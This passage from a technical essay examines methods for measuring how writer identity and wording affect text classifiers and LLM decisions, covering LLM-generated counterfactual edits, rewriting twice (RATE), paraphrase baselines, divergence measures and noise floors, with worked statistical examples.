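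Gat and colleagues trained one classifier, based on a language model called DistilBERT, on the original labels, and another, based on RoBERTa, on GPT-4's labels. They report that the writer's attributes had a stronger effect on the first classifier. They attribute this to GPT-4's many neutral labels, which weakened the correlation they had built into the data. The table above supports this explanation. Tweets by elders were 51 percentage points more likely to be labeled opposed than tweets by teenagers in the original labels, but 20 points more likely in GPT-4's.

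There could be a second reason. If GPT-4 did blur the arguments, the original labels recorded stances that the text no longer expressed, and the writer's voice may have been the best clue DistilBERT had left for predicting them. The classifiers differ in their underlying model as well as their labels, so the comparison cannot show how much the labels alone mattered. Training the same model on both sets of labels would have shown this.

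The paper reports how accurately different methods estimated the effects, but it doesn't give an average effect or a flip rate for either classifier. Readers therefore can't tell how much more often a farmer's tweet was classified as opposed.

### Right size, wrong direction

To test LLM editing as a method, Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT make the same changes to the test tweets as GPT-4. They gave ChatGPT the same prompt, but without the request for a stance. They then compared how the two models' edits affected the classifier.

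Each effect is a list of three differences, one each for the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose. The *distance* between two effects is the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists. The *size error* is the difference between their lengths. The *direction error* is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In these invented cases, the differences are in the order support, neutral, oppose:

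| Effect of GPT-4's edit | Effect of ChatGPT's edit | Distance | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03, +0.01, +0.02 | +0.02, −0.03, +0.01 | 0.06 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| −0.60, +0.10, +0.50 | −0.45, +0.15, +0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

In the first row, both edits barely change the classifier's output, so the distance between their effects is tiny even though the effects point in very different directions. In the second, both edits switch the predicted stance from support to opposition, but ChatGPT's edit has a weaker effect.

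These are the actual errors with a single substitute for GPT-4's edit:

| Classifier trained on | Substitute | Distance | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels | ChatGPT's edit | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4's labels | Best matching method | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4's labels | Random match | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Original labels | ChatGPT's edit | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
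| Original labels | Best matching method | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Original labels | Random match | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Compared with random matches, ChatGPT's edits to the tweets cut the distance and the size error by roughly 60%, but the direction error by only about 15%. Their direction error was higher than that of random matches on the restaurant reviews, which was 0.54 to 0.64. ChatGPT's edits to the reviews, made with the same kind of prompt, had a direction error of 0.26 to 0.35.

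Even the direction errors of 0.65 and 0.74 make the estimates look somewhat better than they are, because both effects are measured from the classifier's output for the same tweet. If the classifier was nearly certain that the tweet expressed opposition, almost any other text will lower that probability, so the effects of two unrelated texts will seem to agree. That probably explains why random matches score below 1.

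Weak effects are one likely cause of the high direction errors. When an edit barely changes the classifier's output, small differences in wording determine the direction of the change, as in the first invented case. Consistent with this, the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels responded less to the writer and had smaller distances but larger direction errors. But the direction error was still 0.65 for the classifier with stronger effects, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 may also differ in how they imitate a farmer's writing. Averaging ten of ChatGPT's edits slightly lowered the direction errors, to 0.68 and 0.61.

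Someone worried about bias most needs to know the direction of an effect, such as whether sounding like a farmer makes the classifier rate a tweet as more or less opposed. These edits often gave the wrong direction for an individual tweet. An average over many tweets would be more trustworthy if the mistakes cancelled out, but it isn't clear from the published errors whether they do.

The distances are also less impressive than they look. Write x for the original tweet, g for GPT-4's edit and c for ChatGPT's. The difference between the two effects is

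[f(g) − f(x)] − [f(c) − f(x)] = f(g) − f(c)

The original tweet cancels out, so the distance is how differently the classifier treats the two edits. It can be at most √2, or about 1.41. If the unedited tweet were the substitute, the estimated effect would always be zero, and the average distance would equal the average size of the effects of GPT-4's edits. Gat and colleagues don't report that size, so there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT's edits did better than the unedited tweets would have.

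Random matching is a weak baseline, and the experiment put every kind of matching at a disadvantage. To test the methods on unfamiliar subjects, Gat and colleagues allowed matches only from other subjects, so every match changed the subject, the confounder that should stay fixed. For example, the closest match for a tweet about feminism might be an elder's tweet about atheism.

### What the planted effect can test

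Planting a correlation is a sensible way to test a measurement method, since an estimate is hard to assess if the classifier may not respond to the attribute at all. But the results can't show how stance classifiers normally treat farmers or teenagers. DistilBERT learned to associate farmers with opposition because the experimenters made sure that two thirds of the farmers' tweets had that label.

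Stance classifiers can have biases that nobody deliberately introduced. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that LLMs misjudge stance partly because they confuse it with sentiment and partly because they favour certain people and topics. These biases concern a text's topic and sentiment rather than who wrote it.

GPT-4's edits, not the planted correlation, supplied the correct answer for each tweet, and the method being tested was another model from the same company with nearly the same prompt. If both models make farmers say "gosh" and "ma", the classifier will react similarly to both edits, and the error will be low even if no farmer writes like that. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a model wrote the standard of comparison, and they warn that GPT-4 may have added its own biases when it changed a writer's gender.

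### Stating an identity or imitating it

Some of the original tweets state who the writer is. In a copy of the data hosted on Hugging Face, one writer says that women don't get the respect "that I get as a man". Another asks, "How can I be a more feminist doctor?" and wonders what "we get wrong as doctors". To make the second writer a farmer, an editor only has to replace "doctor" and "doctors", which leaves the spelling, tone and question the same.

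When GPT-4 made a tweet "sound as if" a farmer had written it, it could change the vocabulary, setting and formality all at once, so the measured effect reflects all of these changes together. A professor who types "cuz", or a farmer who writes like a professor, could get quite a different result. But an edit that only states a new job would not reveal the bias of a classifier that ignores job titles and penalizes informal writing. Later experiments, discussed below, compared different kinds of identity cue directly.

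Editing a tweet to state an identity can break its argument. The man in the first tweet uses his gender as a premise. If the edit made him a woman, she would be saying that women don't get the respect that she gets as a woman, which makes no sense. An LLM could fix this by rewriting the argument, but the edit would then change the content as well as the writer. Labeling an original text "unknown" is also unsafe, since a writer who calls himself a man in a tweet has revealed his gender.

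A tester can ask for a more restrained edit. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses posts from "Am I the Asshole", an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. It prompts an LLM to change the gender of the writer, the other party or both with "the absolute fewest changes possible", updating pronouns and words such as "daughter" but leaving bystanders exactly as they are. Such instructions may not be enough. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* studied edits meant to flip a classifier's prediction and found that LLMs wrote fluently but struggled to keep their changes small.

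Even an LLM that followed its instructions perfectly could not hold everything else fixed. If an edit turns a man who mentions his wife into a woman, it must either change the wife to a husband or put the writer in a same-sex marriage. The prompt for the forum posts requires the LLM to change a partner's gender whenever it changes the writer's, unless the partner is the other party to the conflict, whose gender the tester sets separately.

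## How can you tell whether the edit changed anything else?

An LLM that makes a teenager's tweet sound like a pensioner's may also make off-target changes, such as correcting the spelling. Reading some of the edits can't rule this out. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading edits to confirm that the target attribute has changed, but warns that this is less effective for spotting other changes. If the LLM makes some unwanted change in one edit out of ten, a tester who reads ten pairs has about a 35% chance of never seeing it. Even visible changes that look harmless can matter. For example, an LLM that corrects the typos in every text can shift the classifier's average score.

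Stricter instructions don't solve the problem either. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to rewrite news articles, social media posts and other texts, changing up to three of four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated the four measurements as coordinates and calculated how much of the movement from original to rewrite was at right angles to the requested direction. For the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, this unrequested part was typically 72% as long as the whole movement. Large side effects also remained under every style of prompt they tried on a smaller model, including prompts that told it not to change anything else. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

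### Rewriting twice

The LLM leaves traces in whatever it rewrites, so Reber and colleagues compare two texts that both contain these traces. They developed the method for reward models, which score an LLM's answers and help train it. Their edits changed properties of an answer, such as its length or sentiment, rather than the writer's identity, but the procedure works for any model that turns a text into a number.

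The LLM first rewrites the original text x to change the target attribute, which gives x′. It then rewrites x′ to change the attribute back, which gives x″. The tester compares x′ with x″ instead of with the original.

In this invented example, a classifier estimates the probability that a tweet is abusive:

| Version | Apparent writer | Times rewritten | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | teenager | 0 | 0.70 |
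| x′ | pensioner | 1 | 0.50 |
| x″ | teenager | 2 | 0.60 |

The usual comparison, f(x′) − f(x), gives an effect of −0.20. The corrected one, f(x′) − f(x″), gives −0.10. A teenager appears to have written both x and x″, so the drop of 0.10 from f(x) to f(x″), which is half of the apparent effect of age, presumably comes from the rewriting instead.

To estimate an average effect, the tester does the same with texts by pensioners, having the language model rewrite each one as if a teenager wrote it and then back again. For every text, the tester subtracts the teenager version's score from the pensioner version's. The average difference may depend on whether a teenager or a pensioner wrote the original texts. Reber and colleagues weight the two averages by the number of texts, so with 300 texts by teenagers and 100 by pensioners, the average for the teenagers' texts counts three times as much.

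### When the errors cancel

The correction rests on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two parts. Call them a, which depends on the target attribute and on everything the LLM leaves alone, and b, which depends on the features it disturbs, such as spelling. Then:

f(x) = a(teenager) + b(original)

f(x′) = a(pensioner) + b(first rewrite)

f(x″) = a(teenager) + b(second rewrite)

Subtracting gives:

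f(x′) − f(x) = [a(pensioner) − a(teenager)] + [b(first rewrite) − b(original)]

f(x′) − f(x″) = [a(pensioner) − a(teenager)] + [b(first rewrite) − b(second rewrite)]

The bracket with the two a's is the effect of age. In the usual comparison, the other bracket contains all the LLM's changes to the spelling, and it doesn't shrink as the number of texts grows. In the corrected comparison, it averages out to zero if the other assumption holds, namely that the disturbed features end up in the same state, on average, whichever way the LLM changes the attribute. An LLM that always fixes every typo satisfies this for each text. If the assumption holds only on average, the errors cancel over many texts but not within each one, so the −0.10 for a single tweet could still be wrong.

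Some edits break the assumption about direction. Chang and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B also made a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read. If asking for easier reading also makes the text less formal, then x′ and x″ differ in formality as well as difficulty, and the correction doesn't remove the difference in formality. The same could easily happen with age, because an LLM may add slang for a teenager and remove it for a pensioner. A tester might accept slang as a mediator when measuring the total effect of age, but can't when measuring the direct effect.

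The second rewrite may also fail to restore what the first one removed. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a text about treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o's deliberately unhelpful version began "There are pills and talking" and scored 0.047. When told to make this version helpful again, GPT-4o asked for more details instead, and the score fell to 0.040. By the corrected estimate, helpfulness slightly lowers this text's score, which is hard to believe. Similarly, if an LLM deletes a teenager's remark about her chemistry exam when it rewrites her text as a pensioner's, it cannot recover the remark from the pensioner's version.

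The assumption that the two parts add up is doubtful for classifiers, because their probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If better spelling lowers the log-odds of abuse, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.87. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities removes this distortion, but it doesn't help if the classifier gives pensioners lower abuse scores only when they make typos. After two rewrites the typos are gone, so the tester measures the effect of age in tidy prose, although few tweets are written that way.

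Rewriting twice also lets you check the edits. If the LLM changed only the target attribute each time, the scores of the x″ texts should match those of the originals. Reber and colleagues found that the scores didn't match when GPT-4o changed the sentiment of answers and changed it back. A match would not prove that the edits changed nothing else, though, because an LLM that adds formality in one rewrite and removes it in the other can return every score to its starting point.

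### How well did it work?

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel, then measured whether the opening letter affected a reward model's scores. There was no reason for the letter itself to affect them, but typos did lower them.

One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with "It" again, the spelling stayed correct and the score did not change. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Over the whole collection, the single-rewrite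 estimate moved further from zero as the share of misspelt words increased, while the estimate from RATE, which compares two rewrites, stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues also tested whether making a review longer led a real text classifier, built on DistilBERT, to rate it as more positive. They drew eleven samples of about 9,000 reviews each. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short. A plain comparison of long and short reviews was highly sensitive to the correlation between length and sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative as the correlation grew, so the second rewrite made only a modest difference in this case.

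A third test used 5,148 answers. The researchers did not know the true effect of helpfulness on a reward model's score, but it should have stayed constant as they made helpfulness more correlated with complexity. Again, the estimates from both rewriting methods varied far less than those from the plain comparison, and RATE's varied the least. The procedure is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

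These results show that RATE can remove a large bias, but the typo test is an unusually easy case. A review's opening letter has nothing to do with its spelling, so nothing about the edit would lead GPT-4o to correct typos in one direction and not the other. But spelling is one sign of a writer's age, so an LLM asked to imitate a teenager may put typos back in. None of the experiments changed a writer's identity.

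### Rewriting changes who the writer seems to be

Off-target changes are a particular problem in tests of writer demographics, because rewriting a text can itself change the writer's apparent demographics. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had LLMs polish texts with neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". For age, gender and political party, they trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original speeches of 710 members of the US Congress, then ran the same classifiers on the polished versions.

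The guesses shifted towards Democrat (d = 1.35), older (d = 1.09) and male (d = 0.37). Here d is the average difference between the number of guesses that moved in one direction and the number that moved the other way, measured in standard deviations across repeated training runs of the classifiers. A d of 1.35 therefore means that the shift towards Democrat was very consistent from run to run, but it doesn't measure what share of the Republicans' speeches changed label.

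The guesses also became less accurate. For gender, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Random guessing would score 0.495. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) had used the same speeches with fewer prompts and reported that significant drops were infrequent, so the loss of accuracy seems modest. Part of the shift may also come from the classifiers, which had not been trained on polished text. Human readers might not get the same impression of the writer.

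Even so, this kind of drift can badly distort a test. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.10 higher for men than for women, and any rewriting raises it by a further 0.05 because the LLM's prose sounds more male. Turning a woman into a man then raises the output by 0.15, while turning a man into a woman lowers it by 0.05. Editing only women's texts would therefore overestimate the effect by 50%, and editing only men's texts would underestimate it by 50%. Averaging the effect over equal numbers of edits in each direction, or rewriting twice, would recover 0.10 if the drift is the same in both directions.

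The drift can also make reliance on one attribute look like reliance on another. If an edit to a writer's gender also makes her sound older, a classifier that relies only on age will appear to rely on gender. Rewriting twice helps with this too, because both versions sound older. But both versions are then in the LLM's prose, where the signs of identity are weaker. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, by a quarter of a standard deviation. After polishing, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. A test on polished texts may therefore understate how strongly a classifier reacts to people's own writing.

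### What the other checks miss

Most studies use checks that take less work and accept or reject edits one at a time. These checks don't need to be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate LLM judges, treats faulty edits as error terms and requires only that these errors be small relative to the intended change. An off-target shift of 0.02 matters little if the target attribute's effect is 0.20, but it could account for most of an effect of 0.03.

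An *attribute classifier* predicts the writer's age, gender or job from each version of the text, so a tester can reject edits that change any attribute other than the target. The classifier can check only the attributes it was trained to recognize, and it may fail on rewritten text. In the experiment by Sourati and colleagues, the average F1 score for guessing a speaker's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260 after rewriting, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which studies whether rewriting hides a writer's native language, also never uses a model to classify text that the same model rewrote.

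*Edit distance* measures how much of the text changed, but is a poor guide to what changed. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had an LLM damage the reasoning in research papers, rather than change the author's identity, to test whether automatic reviewers would notice. They also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. The harmless edits were an average distance of 771 from the original, compared with 579 for the damaging ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a more informative measure, the share of changes that fall on words marked as evidence for the label, but people have to mark those words first.

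*Similarity scores* compare numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Sourati and colleagues calculated these scores for their polished texts, and 87% were above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Four members of the team also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated their similarity at 2.97 out of 3 on average. By both measures the LLMs had preserved the content, but neither measured who seemed to have written it, so a high similarity score is compatible with the shifts towards older and male writers.

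A *second LLM as judge* can look for a wider range of problems. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has Claude Opus change the gender of a biography's subject (not its writer) and Claude Sonnet judge the result. Edits must also pass five automatic checks. One checks that the pronouns and other gender markers match the edit. Another checks that the new text has between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original, so a 200-word biography could grow to 260 words and still pass.

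Judges also differ in how low they score bad edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two LLMs score rewrites from 1 to 10. For edits meant to remove a feature, the two judges gave similar scores to the paper's own careful rewrites (9.32 and 9.19), but random edits got 1.82 from one and 4.21 from the other. A judge may also miss the same changes as the editor. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) checks its edited transcripts with another copy of Llama 3 70B, the model it uses elsewhere. If that model doesn't detect a change in tone, a second copy probably won't either.

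To check an LLM judge's approvals, Dycke and Gurevych had three postgraduate researchers review 92 damaging edits, made to 10 papers, that the LLM had already approved. The last column of the table shows how much the reviewers agreed with each other on a subset of 25 edits, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question to the reviewers | Yes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the planned change break the paper's reasoning? | 88% | 0.46 |
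| Is the planned change plausible? | 91.3% | 0.57 |
| Does the edited text make the paper unsound? | 90.2% | 0.20 |
| Is the edited text plausible? | 91.3% | 0.62 |
| Did the edit change only what it had to? | 79.4% | 0.57 |

The LLM judge was supposed to enforce all of these standards. According to the reviewers, it did worst on the last one, about off-target changes, and let through roughly one faulty edit in five.

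*Human review* is also unreliable, because reviewers often disagreed about whether an edit had achieved its purpose (third row). For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.20 means that two reviewers give the same answer only about 60% of the time. Some disagreed over edits that inserted the word "significant", which one reader may take as a statistical claim and another as a figure of speech. Reviewers could disagree at least as easily about whether a tweet still sounds like a farmer's.

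Reviewers look at one pair at a time, so even if they agree perfectly, they can easily miss a slight shift in tone that runs through every edit. Such a shift shows up only in averages over many texts. Dycke and Gurevych therefore didn't rely on their reviewers alone. They also ran the harmless edits through every automatic reviewer to measure how much its output changed when nothing important in the text had changed.

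## How much would any rewording have changed the prediction?

Even a perfect edit has to change some words, and a language model may react to new wording regardless of its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how often this happens. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice diagnostic questions, leaving out those where gender was medically relevant. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. They then had an LLM reword one sentence of each original question without changing its meaning or the patient's gender, and the 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.1% of them.

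The 14.1% is a *paraphrase baseline*, which measures how much the output changes after rewordings that keep the meaning and alter about as many words as the edit under test. The gender swap flipped 14.9% of the answers, and the extra 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Without the baseline, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence that the model relied on the patient's gender. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrases flipped 6.0%. Chance is a less likely explanation there (p = 0.038), but the difference is only about a fifth of the raw flip rate.

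Rewriting every text twice, as described above, removes the changes that an LLM makes whenever it edits, but it would not solve this problem. A classifier can still react to a single swapped word, such as "woman" for "man", in ways that have little to do with gender. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. Changing a patient's stated gender requires changing the words, so the edit always tests gender and wording together.

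### Matching the size of the edit

To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues have each paraphrase change about the same share of tokens as the edit it will be compared with. To set this target, they count the tokens the edit inserts, deletes or replaces and divide by the number of tokens in the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original, tell it what share of the tokens it changed, and have it try again until it comes within half a percentage point of the target. If 50 attempts fail, they normally use the closest one below the target.

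One original is a Reddit post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of its 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase needs to change about as much text as the edit because larger rewordings flip more predictions. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its prediction about whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of the cases. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens, it did so in 14%. A comparison would therefore hide an edit's effect if the paraphrase changed much more text than the edit did, and exaggerate it if the paraphrase changed much less.

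Paraphrases matched the size of small edits far more often than that of large ones. Of the 157 paraphrases with a target of 5% or less, 153 came close enough. Of the 196 with a target above 20%, only 43 did, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. One edit, which made the sneezing post much more expressive, took 222 token changes, nearly four times the length of the post, while the best paraphrase made 142.

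Paraphrase baselines have a serious problem in tests of the writer's identity, because they may include some of the effect that the tester wants to measure. An LLM that imitates a farmer or a teenager may replace most of a tweet, so the paraphrase has to replace most of it too. But Sourati and colleagues found that LLM rewording can itself make a writer sound older and more male, so a heavy paraphrase of a teenager's tweet may change the writer's apparent age.

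### Size and direction

Because a flip rate misses changes that don't cross the threshold, Yang and colleagues also measure how far each text's probabilities move, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Write P and Q for the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M for the average of the two:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02. For each text, they subtract the divergence for the paraphrase from the divergence for the edit, then test whether the average difference is above zero.

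In simulations that added artificial noise to real model outputs, this test often detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. However, it needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial LLMs don't provide.

The divergence has no sign. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 gives the same 0.02 as a fall. To measure direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression. They set d to +1 when the edit makes the person female and −1 when it makes the person male. Δ is the log-odds of an answer after the gender swap, minus the log-odds after the paraphrase:

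Δ = β·d + error

The coefficient β is the average shift towards or away from that answer when an edit changes the person to female. With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, any drift that both directions share cancels out, as in the example of men's and women's texts above.

They checked the unsigned measures with two controls. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed 87% of its answers and the 70B model 96%, far more than after paraphrasing. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the 8B model, four of five measures showed no more change than paraphrasing caused, and the fifth barely reached significance (p = 0.046). These results show that the measures can detect a change and don't constantly raise false alarms. They give little evidence about whether the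 measures can detect weak biases, because swapping the patient's gender reverses the correct answer.

### Re-examining earlier findings

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs with 36 medical students. They took cancer patients' queries and health questions from a Reddit forum, where the patient is often also the writer. They used Llama-3-8B to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the language more uncertain or more colourful. The LLMs and the students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed resources such as a lab test.

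Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the edited one. It was higher for the students than for the LLMs on nearly every comparison, and they concluded that gender and style influenced the LLMs more.

But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that never changes an answer scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if it says "yes" to half the cases, 0.06 if it says "yes" to 99 out of 100, and zero if it always says "yes". The LLMs recommended resources in nearly every case and managing at home in almost none, so they should score low even if they ignore gender completely.

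Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 cases with two of the LLMs and added matched paraphrases for comparison. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. After correction for the number of tests, five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model, and none of the gender tests was. On the question of managing at home, colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

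The choice of baseline greatly affected the results for style. When the baseline was a fixed sentence added at the start of the text, "A family member came with me to the appointment," both uncertain and colourful language had significant effects. Those edits changed far more of the text than adding one sentence did, so part of the apparent effect probably came from the amount of rewording. The gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline.

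Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios in which an LLM answers yes or no about a person. They compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 variations in gender, race or age. For Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 variations changed the output significantly more than a paraphrase did on any of the five measures.

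They did find an effect in *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies. They swapped the gender of each biography's subject and asked Qwen3-32B whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 (p far below 10⁻²⁰). But the gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed which answer was more likely. If the two answers were equally likely, the shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

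### When equal flip rates hide an effect

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 tweets. Paraphrasing the tweets flips 100 of the labels, and rewriting them to make the writer sound older also flips 100. Of the paraphrase flips, 50 go from acceptable to abusive and 50 go the other way. Of the age flips, 90 go from acceptable to abusive and 10 go the other way. The flip rates are identical, but making the writer sound older raises the number of tweets labelled abusive by 80.

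So, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, finding two flip rates indistinguishable doesn't show that gender had no effect. Their samples are also small enough to miss real effects. With 100 cases and about 10 flips from each kind of edit, the gender swap's flip rate would have to be roughly 11 percentage points higher than the other edit's to pass their corrected threshold.

The 919 diagnosis questions give a more precise but still rough estimate. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the 8B model's 0.8-point difference, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +3 points. That range includes the 1.4 points found for the 70B model, so the two experiments don't show that the smaller model relies on gender any less.

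Divergence measures are more sensitive than flip rates, but they can also miss a consistent shift in one direction. Suppose rewording shifts the log-odds at random, with a typical size of σ, and the person's race adds a constant shift τ. The typical size of the combined shift is √(σ² + τ²). If τ is half of σ, that is only 12% larger than the effect of rewording alone, and a difference that small is hard to detect in 70 scenarios. But the average signed shift would be more than four standard errors from zero.

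That considerably weakens the null result on DiscrimEval. Yang and colleagues used only unsigned tests there because, they say, comparing several groups with one reference person doesn't fit their regression as neatly as swapping gender in both directions. But they could have compared each group's average signed shift with that of its paraphrases. Without that comparison, the shift of 1.00 for Black people is unexplained.

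Comparing a signed shift with zero would not be enough, because paraphrases can also shift predictions in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain experiment, in which GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, decides whether to refuse pain treatment to patients of different races and genders. The average probability of refusal shifted significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups of patients and in 18 of 28 comparisons between a case and its own paraphrase.

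When they subtracted the shift caused by paraphrasing, they found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 or two newer models. But they tested only for a disadvantage. For Black patients in GPT-2, the one-sided p-value was 0.999, so a two-sided test would have shown a significant shift towards treatment. Every swap in that analysis went from white to Black, and a drift in the paraphrases could have produced the same result.

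Testers can record the direction of flips even without access to probabilities. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does this for LLMs that judge whether a passage is biased. It adds noise that keeps the passage's meaning, then counts separately how often a judge's label changes from unbiased to biased and how often the reverse happens. If the noise didn't consistently push labels in one direction, the two counts should be about equal.

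A paraphrase baseline can also be too high. If a paraphrase changes the medical meaning, the model's answer should sometimes change too. Even "fairly intense" may sound slightly worse than "somewhat intense" to a doctor. Such changes raise the baseline, so a real effect of the edit under test may not exceed it.

### Running the same text twice

Because an LLM normally picks its tokens at random, it may give different answers to the same text. The *noise floor* is how often its answer changes when the unedited text is run again. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows why a flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise floor, and why it can mislead even when the noise floor is known.

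Suppose a model says "yes" to the original text with probability p and to the edited text with probability q = p + δ. The tester runs each text once. The answers differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, so

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the original text differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Call this the reference floor. Subtracting it gives

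flip rate − reference floor = δ(1 − 2p)

If p is above one half and the edit makes "yes" more likely, the result is negative even though the edit has an effect, because the edit produces fewer flips than running the original twice.

A fairer comparison averages the floors of the two texts, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). The average is p + q − p² − q², so

flip rate − averaged floor = p² + q² − 2pq = δ²

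This can't be negative, but it is tiny when δ is small. In each row below, the edit raises the chance of "yes" by 0.1:

| Chance of "yes", original | Chance of "yes", edited | Flip rate | Reference floor | Averaged floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the edit moves the model closer to certainty, where its repeated answers to the same text differ less often. A tester who compared 0.26 with the reference floor of 0.32 might conclude that the attribute makes no difference. The effect is an excess of 0.01 over the averaged floor. Even a tester who knew that floor exactly would need about 7,700 texts for the excess to reach two standard errors. The rate of "yes" answers differs by 0.1 between the two versions, and that difference reaches two standard errors with only 100 texts.

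Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing direction with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers to check whether one direction of change is more common. When they simulated a rise of 0.1 in every case's probability, the test detected it 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and almost never with 16. When half of the probabilities rose and half fell, it detected an effect only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. Finding effects that cancel out requires several runs of both versions of each text.

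Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. They then changed names and other signs of identity in scenarios such as job and loan applications. The average flip rate across 11 LLMs was 2.2%, and it stayed below 5% in all ten kinds of decision. They took this to imply that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective, which may be true, but a flip rate below the 5% baseline doesn't establish it. A single baseline also can't fit every model and kind of decision, since some are much less stable than others.

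### How large is the noise floor?

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors with FairMedAgent, software that takes an LLM through the stages of a patient's care, from triage to documentation. They wrote 16 cases, ran each one ten times without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the same case by Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the LLM had no criteria.

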